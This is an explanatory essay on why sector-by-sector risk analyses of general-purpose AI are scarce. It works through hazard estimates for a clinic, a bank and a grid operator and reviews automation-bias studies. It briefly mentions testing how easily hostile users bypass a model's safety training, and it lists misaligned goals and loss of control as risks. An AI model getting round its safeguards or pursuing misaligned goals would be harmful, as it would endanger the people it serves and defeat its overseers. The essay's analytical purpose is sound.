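# Analysing the risks of general AI sector by sector, and why it is rarely done

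## What it means to analyse the risk of general AI in one sector

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task and was not built for one use. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The same model can summarise a patient's record, explain an overdraft fee or write computer code. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. The report surveys the evidence on advanced AI, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

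A sector is a field of activity where people use AI, such as healthcare, finance or electricity supply. It differs from a risk category, which is a type of harm or cause (fraud, loss of privacy, loss of human control) that can occur in any sector. Many writers call both "domains". Analysing the risk of general AI in a sector means asking what can go wrong when a hospital, bank or utility uses it for particular work, how likely that is, how bad it would be and what would prevent it. Such analyses are scarce, a gap that *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) had already pointed out.

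Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, and definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues mean a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while McLean and colleagues use the term for anything at human level or above. Earlier papers on AGI risk described a distant prospect. McLean and colleagues, relying on publications from 2011 and 2016, estimated that AI would overtake human intelligence between 2040 and 2070. Those estimates predate ChatGPT, and anyone who started from them had to imagine both the system and its effects. Analysts today can study general-purpose models that hospitals and banks already use, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

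### Hazards, vulnerability and who knows what

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is a hazard, but it causes harm only if someone takes that dose. Vulnerability is how exposed a sector is to a hazard and how badly it would be hurt. The same hour-long chatbot outage is a nuisance to a clinic whose receptionists still answer the phone, but a serious problem for one that has let them go. Bengio and colleagues use "vulnerability" in the narrower computer security sense of a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The level of risk combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences, so a rare disaster and a daily annoyance can have similar levels of risk.

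Two kinds of organisation share the responsibility. A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use. OpenAI, for example, is a developer, and a hospital that buys access to an OpenAI model is a deployer. The roles overlap in practice, because many companies build products on someone else's model, and a large bank may do so for its own staff. The distinction still matters because the developer knows how it trained the model and how the model did in tests, while the hospital knows how its nurses actually work, including at night.

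### A sector-level assessment, step by step

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to draft replies to the messages that patients send through its website. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians reported using AI for drafts of this kind.

The analysts start with the intended use, meaning the system's purpose, users and setting. They need a description as specific as "drafts replies to adult patients about appointments, test results and current medicines, for a nurse to check and send", rather than just "drafts replies to patients". They then describe the work around the chatbot: how many messages arrive in a day, how long a nurse has for each, which records the chatbot can see and whether those records are up to date. They also note the existing safeguards against mistakes reaching patients. In this clinic, a nurse reads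 every draft, and the prescribing software warns of dangerous combinations of medicines.

The next step is to search for hazards. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the AI might draft a reply saying yes, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. The prescribing software will not catch the error, because she can buy ibuprofen without a prescription and nobody enters it, so the nurse is the only remaining check. Accurate drafts can also be hazardous. If a message mentions chest pain, a polite, accurate draft about booking an appointment could make it look routine. Engineers have formal methods for finding hazards, both in parts that can break and in the way people and equipment interact.

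The analysts then estimate how often each hazard would get through. Say the clinic sends *N* replies a week, a share *p* of the drafts contains a dangerous error about a medicine, and the nurses catch a share *c* of those errors. The number of dangerous replies that reach patients each week is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*).

With 400 replies a week, one bad draft in 200 and nurses who catch nine in ten of them, 0.2 dangerous replies go out a week, or one every five weeks. If the drafts are good for so long that the nurses begin to skim and catch only half of the bad ones, one dangerous reply goes out every week, five times as many, even though the model has not changed. Trusting a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias, and Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that AI tools encourage it.

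The level of risk depends on how much harm bad replies cause, as well as how many there are. Most patients who take ibuprofen on bad advice will come to no harm, but a few will end up in hospital, so the analysts need a doctor to judge how likely each outcome is. These numbers are often rough, but analysts can use them to see where a safeguard would do the most good. If the weak point is the nurses' attention, the clinic might send every message that mentions a medicine to a pharmacist, or insert a few drafts with known errors and count how many the nurses catch. It could also narrow the intended use to exclude medicines.

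At the end the clinic has a risk register, which is a list of hazards with a level of risk, a safeguard and a responsible person for each. It has also decided whether to go ahead with the chatbot, go ahead within limits, or not use it. Some organisations add an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. None of this stays valid for long. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, with governance (who decides, and who answers for it) at the centre. The clinic will have to repeat the analysis when the model, the staffing or the patients change.

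### The same chatbot in a bank

A model-level assessment examines the model itself, not the clinic that uses it. Testers question the model and measure, for instance, how many medical exam questions it answers correctly, how easily a hostile user can bypass its safety training, or whether it could help someone make a weapon. One set of such tests can serve every buyer, so a bank that uses the same model to answer customers' questions can read the same results as the clinic, even though the two share very little else.

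| What goes in | Clinic | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Draft replies for a nurse to check and send | Answer customers directly, at any hour |
| Tasks | Appointments, test results, medicines | Fees, payments, lost cards |
| People | Nurses; patients, some of them very ill | Customers, some of them in the hands of a fraudster; call-centre staff for hard cases |
| Equipment | Patient records, prescribing software | Account records, payment system |
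| Existing safeguards | The nurse's check, warnings about medicines | Payment limits, fraud alerts, a complaints procedure |

In the formula above, the bank's *c* is zero for whatever the chatbot tells a customer, because no employee reads the answer first. If the chatbot gives 40,000 answers a day and gets one in 200 wrong, it gives 200 wrong answers a day. Most may cost someone a small fee, which the bank can refund. A test of the model can't settle whether that is better or worse than one bad reply about ibuprofen every five weeks. The test only helps estimate *p*, and only roughly, because *p* also depends on what patients and customers ask.

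Some direct evidence suggests that test scores are a poor guide to how models perform in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than their more reliable counterparts, yet scored about as well on standard tests. Many clinics and banks would want a chatbot that sounds warm. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Tests still have some value, because a model that fails medical questions under test conditions is unlikely to do better in a clinic, but a pass is much weaker evidence than a fail of how a model will perform in practice.

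### Why generality causes trouble

Narrow products need much less of this work because they have a specific intended use. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms, for example, is meant for certain images, taken on certain machines and read by a radiologist. The maker can test it on that task, a regulator can check the test, and a hospital that tries it on something else knows that it is going beyond the intended use. A general-purpose model has no stated use, or one so broad that it rules out very little. Its developer cannot list all the uses, let alone test them. Bengio and colleagues note that the variety of possible uses makes it very hard to design tests that anticipate every way of failing, and that when one model serves many sectors, developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything that depends on it.

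The deployer therefore has to state the intended use, but may know little about the model. Some figures for UK finance come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which underlies the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important to their business, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of the firms said that they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they were describing themselves, so the exact percentages deserve limited weight. If anything,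 firms probably overstate how well they understand what they have bought.

Staff also find new uses for a general AI system after their organisation buys it. Physicians in the American Medical Association survey reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI in their practice, up from 1.1 in 2023. The share who use it to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. A clinic that assessed its chatbot only for drafting letters may find a year later that its doctors also ask it about treatment, a use that nobody chose or assessed.

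### How widely the three sectors use general models

Most surveys cover AI of any kind, so their figures mix general-purpose models with narrow ones. AI in this broad sense is now routine in much of healthcare and finance, but there is little evidence on its use in infrastructure.

In the American Medical Association's survey of January and February 2026, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.) The most common uses were reading and paperwork, which suggests that physicians were using general-purpose language models or products built on them. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. By November, use seems to have shifted somewhat towards clinical decisions. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*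 (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that has its own AI products, in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI every day, increasingly to support clinical decisions.

Counts of businesses show much lower AI use. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.3% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, almost the same as the 25.0% for all businesses, according to the Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Much of the gap between this and the 72% figure probably comes from what each survey counts. The Census category includes child care, and it counts a small practice as one business, just as it does a hospital. It also includes nursing and residential homes, which use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. AI use is rising in any case. The rate for all businesses was between 17% and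 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), although the Bureau reworded its question in October.

Finance is further along in adopting AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) takes its adoption figure from the Bank of England's survey, which also counts older machine learning. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of the same firms had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Only 2% gave those agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let them execute trades within a year. In the United States, the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* puts finance and insurance just behind the leading sectors, where nearly four in ten businesses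 use AI. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) comes closer to measuring general-purpose AI, because it tracks individuals' reported use of generative AI at work. Among the five industries it compares, use is highest in finance and professional services.

There is little data on AI use in infrastructure. In the national Census figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, transport, agriculture and construction trail the knowledge-intensive sectors. The figures don't establish how widely AI is used in electricity and water, and a count of businesses would be a poor guide to risk there anyway, since a single grid operator can affect more people than a thousand haulage firms.

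## How few studies there are, and how they were counted

Nobody appears to have directly counted sector-level risk assessments of general-purpose AI. The closest counts cover journal articles about AGI, papers from leading AI companies and universities, and US federal policy documents. They all suggest a shortage, but each has gaps, and none includes unpublished internal assessments, such as those a hospital might do.

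### Sixteen articles on the risks of AGI

On 26 August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the risks of AGI. They looked for a term such as "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" or "technological singularity" together with a word such as "risk", "safety" or "accident". They found 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. They rejected 80 of these on the title and abstract and six more after reading the full text, which left 11. They found 18 more candidates in the reference lists of those 11 articles and kept five, for a total of 16.

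Half of the 16 studies are philosophical discussions of questions such as whether people could keep a superintelligent machine confined, or what values it should have. Five use a model, such as a fault tree (a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it). Two examine whether current risk management standards and United Nations law could cope with AGI, and one surveys what people think about AGI.

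Only three articles say what the AGI would do. The survey, by Chen and Lee (2019), covers 12 occupations as well as self-driving cars and smart homes. Bradley (2020) discusses an AGI whose only function is to be malicious. Narain and colleagues (2019) place theirs in manufacturing, communication and a third sector, which McLean and colleagues give as technology in one passage and energy in another. No article is about healthcare or defence. Chen and Lee's 12 occupations include "surgeon", but they asked people how they feel about an artificial surgeon and did not assess the risks of one.

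McLean and colleagues consider the missing descriptions a serious limitation, because most formal risk assessment methods require a description of a system's tasks and goals. The more advanced methods also require a description of the wider system around those tasks. The analysts in the clinic example could not have found the ibuprofen hazard if they had known only that the clinic planned to use "an AI", and 13 of the 16 articles describe the AI in no more detail than that.

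One weakness of the count is that McLean and colleagues left out conference papers, preprints, books and reports, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. This could have reduced the total considerably. An earlier review of catastrophic AGI risk that they mention, by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), has 314 references, fewer than a third of them to peer-reviewed journal articles. But they describe the rest of the AGI literature as mainly books and commentaries, which are unlikely to contain a hazard analysis of a hospital, for example. The count therefore probably misses a lot of writing about AGI but few sector assessments. Defence may be an exception, since nine of the 45 AGI projects in a 2017 survey had military connections, and McLean and colleagues suggest that any military research on the risks may be confidential.

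The search term has also become less useful over time. Someone who studies ChatGPT in a hospital today will probably call it a "large language model", and a search for "artificial general intelligence" would miss the paper. The 16 articles are good evidence of how people wrote about AGI up to 2020, but we can learn almost nothing from them about research on the general-purpose models that hospitals and banks have adopted since.

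### Has anyone updated the count?

No later review seems to have repeated the count by sector. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed a neighbouring literature, on the idea that AI threatens human existence, looking for the unspoken assumptions behind the arguments. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers general-purpose models more directly. It started from 1,781 documents, 13 times as many as McLean and colleagues, partly because it included work without peer review. The measured size of "the literature on AI risk" therefore depends partly on what reviewers include. The taxonomy classifies risks but doesn't show how many of the documents examine a particular sector.

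Individual studies have begun to fill the gaps. *When tomorrow comes* is a risk assessment of an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. The researchers found five main categories of risk, two of which (badly aligned goals and superintelligence) are new to conventional safety management. McLean and colleagues had looked for this kind of study in defence and found none.

In healthcare, Armitage (2025) complained in *Artificial general intelligence* that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threats of AGI. The paper is an opinion piece by a family doctor and gives no count to support this claim. Armitage also classes all current AI as narrow, so the complaint is about a future technology and would hold even if hospitals had thoroughly assessed the chatbots they use now.

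### What the leading AI institutions publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers about systems that already exist. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Their main finding is that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers deal with high-stakes topics in the use of AI.

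Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 safety papers. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, 217 of the 3,578 academic papers and 67 of the 1,527 corporate papers dealt with a high-stakes topic.

| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Share that is safety research |
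|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 217 and 67, perhaps because some papers fall under two topics.)

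Most of these topics are risk categories or business practices. Of the three sectors discussed here, only medicine and finance appear, and together they make up about 2.5% of the academic papers and 1.2% of the corporate ones. These shares overstate the amount of risk research, since a paper on how well a model summarises financial reports counts as a finance paper. Based on the percentages in the last column, about 24 papers concern safety or reliability, 16 in medicine and 8 in finance. They span just over five years and come from eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues chose for their importance in AI research.

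The true number could be higher or lower than the count. Strauss and colleagues found the medical papers by searching titles and abstracts for "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance", so they missed any paper that mentioned only doctors and patients there. For finance they searched for "finance" or "financial", which may also have picked up papers that mention the financial cost of training a model. They had no search terms for electricity, water or transport. They used an OpenAI model to identify which papers were about safety from their titles and abstracts.

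The choice of institutions probably matters more than any of this. If doctors study a chatbot on their own wards, their paper is counted only if at least one author works at one of the eleven institutions. The people best placed to do sector-level research are often in hospitals, banks and regulators. So the figures are poor evidence of how much anyone knows about AI in medicine, though they are decent evidence that the leading AI institutions give little attention to particular sectors. This is especially true of the companies, which published one medical paper for every six from the academic institutions.

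Testing and evaluation is one of the largest branches of safety research. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models estimate how much of that work deals substantively with systems after release. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, though both models left many papers unclassified. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), has the same totals and also covers papers only up to March 2025.

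### What US federal documents cover

Government attention differs from research, but it also shows which sectors people have thought about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that never became law, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The analysis used a language model's scores of how fully each document covers 14 sectors and 24 risk categories.

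| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 145 | 21% | 39% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |

Hung and colleagues then compared this coverage with how vulnerable each sector is, using ratings from 1 to 5 that 272 experts gave in an earlier survey. For each pair of a risk and a sector they calculated a sector share:

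sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk.

For example, 160 documents mention fraud and manipulation, and 20% of those also mention finance, so the sector share is 0.2. To compare this with the experts' rating *v*, they put the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share:

divergence = (*v* − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share.

The experts gave finance a 5 for fraud, which becomes 1 on the new scale, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For each sector, Hung and colleagues squared the 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives extra weight to large mismatches.

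Finance has the largest divergence of all 14 sectors. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 in 17 of the 24 risk categories, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it. Hung and colleagues also calculated a second score that accounts for how detailed the coverage is, and finance and healthcare do worst on it. The result for finance holds when they vary the method, but healthcare changes places with national security under one variation.

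But the size of a divergence means very little. Finance would score zero on fraud only if every document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance, even documents about students plagiarising with AI, because plagiarism belongs to the same risk category. Hung and colleagues point out that most divergences are positive by construction and that the scores are useful only for ranking sectors.

The ranking is also limited by its archive, which typically leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI. Finance and healthcare are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the economy. A general rule that requires banks to check every model they rely on also covers their chatbots, but it is not counted here. Legislators may have written fewer AI rules for banks because banks already had so many others. Hung and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that general rules fully deal with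 problems such as opaque decisions by AI. Their result is a good reason to look more closely at finance and healthcare, but it can't show that either is badly governed. It is even weaker evidence about research, since a short clause in a bill may rest on years of analysis or none.

### The gaps that the International AI Safety Report names

Bengio and colleagues describe gaps in the evidence but do not count studies. They report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks, and on how far those risks can be reduced in real-world settings. They want researchers to have more data on how people use models. Some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may only show up in real use. Systematic tests of AI agents' reliability remain limited and unstandardised. They also found little empirical evidence on whether agents built on the same model fail together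 once deployed.

The clinic's analysts would want most of these numbers and would struggle to find them. But part of the gap comes from what the writers chose to cover. Bengio and colleagues organise their chapters by risk, such as cyberattacks, reliability and loss of control, and have none on a sector. They also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Finding little about banks in the report therefore doesn't show that little exists.

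*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a later survey published in November 2026, describes a similar imbalance. It reports that evidence on catastrophic risks still comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments, while in critical systems the number of high-risk deployments is growing and the risks of failure and overreliance are rising. These deployments create more opportunities to study AI in use in such systems.

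### What is scarce and what is not

There is plenty of research on AI in particular sectors. Many studies examine language models in medicine. Besides the study of more than 300,000 real interactions, Bengio and colleagues cite one in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and they refer to documented cases of misdiagnosis and financial loss. Hung and colleagues cite a systematic review by Vuković and colleagues (2025) of the trends and regulatory problems that AI brings to financial services. Research on narrow AI covers every sector, but McLean and colleagues excluded it from their review because they were interested only in AGI.

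This work is useful, but much of it covers only part of the calculation. A figure such as 19% is an estimate of *p* in the clinic's formula for one set of questions, and the clinic would still have to work out the rest of the formula. Studies of narrow AI can cover more, because the program has a fixed job in a known setting, but their findings do not transfer easily to a model that staff keep using in new ways.

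Few published studies seem to take a general-purpose system, state what it does in a sector, examine the people and equipment around it, and estimate both how often it will cause harm and how serious the harm will be. The evidence for this shortage is indirect. Strauss and colleagues looked in too few places to establish it, and Hung and colleagues counted something else. A proper search of the medical and financial journals could therefore turn up a fair number of such studies.

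The case is much stronger for AGI. McLean and colleagues found only a few articles that mention a sector. Of those that say what the AGI would do in that sector, one is an opinion survey and another models how the technology might spread. The imagined combat aircraft does add something, but it is only a single example.

There isn't even a weak count of studies on infrastructure. Strauss and colleagues did not search for them, and Hung and colleagues put power and water companies in the same sector as shops and warehouses.

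## How the same error does different harm in different sectors

A dangerous reply about ibuprofen and a wrong answer about an overdraft fee can come from the same fault in the same model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. Four numbers account for much of the difference:

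expected harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *c*

The first three numbers come from the clinic's formula. *N* is now the number of decisions a year, *p* is still the share that the AI gets wrong, and *d* is the new name for the share of errors that someone catches or reverses in time. The new number, *c*, is the average harm from an error that gets through.

Speed and tight coupling also matter, through their effects on *d* and *c*. Speed limits how many errors anyone can catch. A pharmacist may have hours to stop a wrong prescription, but a payment can be gone in seconds. Tight coupling means the parts of a system depend closely on each other, so one failure sets off more and *c* rises. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes this risk in power grids, where an overloaded line can trigger a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout.

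### One error rate in three sectors

Suppose a chain of clinics, a bank and a grid operator all use a model that makes one error per thousand decisions. The grid operator's model recommends which lines to connect or disconnect. All the figures here are invented.

| | Clinics | Bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (*N*) | 1,000,000 prescriptions | 10,000,000 payments | 2,000 switching recommendations |
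| Error rate (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Errors a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Share caught or reversed (*d*) | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Harm from each (*c*) | One patient harmed | $5,000 | $200 million |
| Expected harm a year | 100 patients harmed | $500,000 | $20 million |

The bank's model makes ten times as many errors as the clinics' model, but the same number get through. The grid operator takes a wrong action only about once in ten years, yet its expected loss is 40 times the bank's. The formula can't rank the clinics against the other two unless someone puts a price on an injured patient. At $5,000 per patient, the clinics' expected loss would equal the bank's, and at $200,000 it would equal the grid operator's.

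The three need different safeguards because a full check is not equally worthwhile in each. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a break-even rule, under which a full check is worthwhile when the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of a missed error. In its test, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error led to ten hours of lost time, so checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%.

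If the bank hired people to check every payment for one minute, at 50 cents per check, it would spend $5 million a year to prevent at most $500,000 of losses. It would do better with automatic limits, a delay on unusual payments and quick refunds. The grid operator could have a second engineer spend an hour checking every recommendation, at $100 per check, for $200,000 a year. If that engineer caught even a tenth of the remaining errors, the checks would save ten times what they cost. But some wrong actions would still get through, so the operator also needs to reduce *c*, for instance by keeping enough spare capacity that the effects of one wrong action cannot spread.

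The clinics are in between. An extra minute of a pharmacist's time for each prescription, at $60 an hour, would cost about $1 million a year, or at least $10,000 for each injury prevented. That may well be worth paying, but the clinics could probably get most of the benefit for much less by checking only the medicines that are dangerous in the wrong dose.

A better model would help all three, since halving *p* halves the expected harm. But organisations may also use a better model more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

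### When people stop catching errors

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but automation bias can lower it, as when the clinic's nurses began to skim. A given drop in *d* increases harm by a larger proportion where *d* is high. Harm doubles at the clinics if *d* falls from 90% to 80%, and at the bank if it falls from 99% to 98%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured something close to *d* among programmers. The researchers gave 36 people short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code, and planted errors in some of the code. Some errors made the automatic checks fail. Others were silent, meaning the code passed the checks, though the participants knew these covered only basic functions. The participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time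 they took was more informative than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one error-free task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast attention fades.

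Physicians are vulnerable too, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Errors in half of the suggestions should have made the physicians suspicious, and staff who see one error in a thousand get much less warning.

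Advice to check the AI's sources doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then decide again after seeing an AI system's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but abandoning 23 right ones. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, physicians who thought that no citation supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that one did kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

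The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran experiments with 1,372 people who could consult an AI on reasoning puzzles. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), using the AI also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. With a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback, people rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Few workplaces, however, can tell staff straight away that they have approved a mistake.

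### Why some studies find much less over-reliance

Some studies report very low rates, partly because they divide by all observations rather than only those in which the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice misled pathologists in 0.2% of observations, or 12 of 5,264. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate when it was wrong is 10%. The 0.2% corresponds to *p* × (1 − *d*) in the formula, and it is low more because the AI was rarely wrong than because the pathologists caught its errors.

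*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and could change their answer after receiving advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. As a share of only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish the cause. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and an organisation whose staff do this loses much of the benefit of the AI.

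Experts doing their normal work may also be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the formula's terms, time pressure seems to have raised *c* without changing *d*.

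These findings suggest that laboratory results overstate the problem among experts. But laboratory results could also understate it, because real errors are much rarer than planted ones. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for general-purpose AI, a better model lowers *d* as well as *p*, which removes some of the expected gain.

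Paying for results can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the accuracy of checked work as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the chance that the checker catches an error, the same as *d*. If *p* is 0.001, an employee who catches nine errors in ten delivers work that is 99.99% correct, compared with 99.9% for one who checks nothing. An employer who looks only at results can hardly tell them apart. The paper proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

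### Keeping the checks working

An employer can instead test checkers directly by planting known errors, as the clinic might. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this test. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval do the checking, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Physicians defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, so a clinic could ask for the physician's diagnosis before showing the AI's suggestion. Corrections should also be easy to make. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

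Warnings can help if they point to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's suggestions, half of them with deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Better presentation alone may help less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

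### What an average leaves out

Multiplying four averages gives the right answer only if the four are unrelated, and often they are not. A model is likely to make more errors on complicated patients, whose cases are also harder to check and who suffer more from a mistake. The true harm is therefore greater than the product of the averages. Errors can also occur together, for example when a faulty update reaches many deployments at once.

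Attackers create this kind of connection on purpose. An error rate of 0.001 might mean that the model gets one kind of request in a thousand wrong. Ordinary customers rarely make that kind of request, but a fraudster who discovers it will make only that kind, so *p* is close to 1 for the fraudster's payments. The fraudster will also choose large payments and a night when few staff are on duty. If 200 payments of $50,000 go through before anyone notices, the bank loses $10 million, 20 times its expected loss for a year.

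Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. The bank can expect roughly 80 to 120 losses in most years, so it will soon notice if its estimate is wrong. The grid operator's losses average $20 million a year, but it loses nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one. If wrong actions occur independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of going ten years without one is about 37%, so a clean ten-year record doesn't show that the system is safe.

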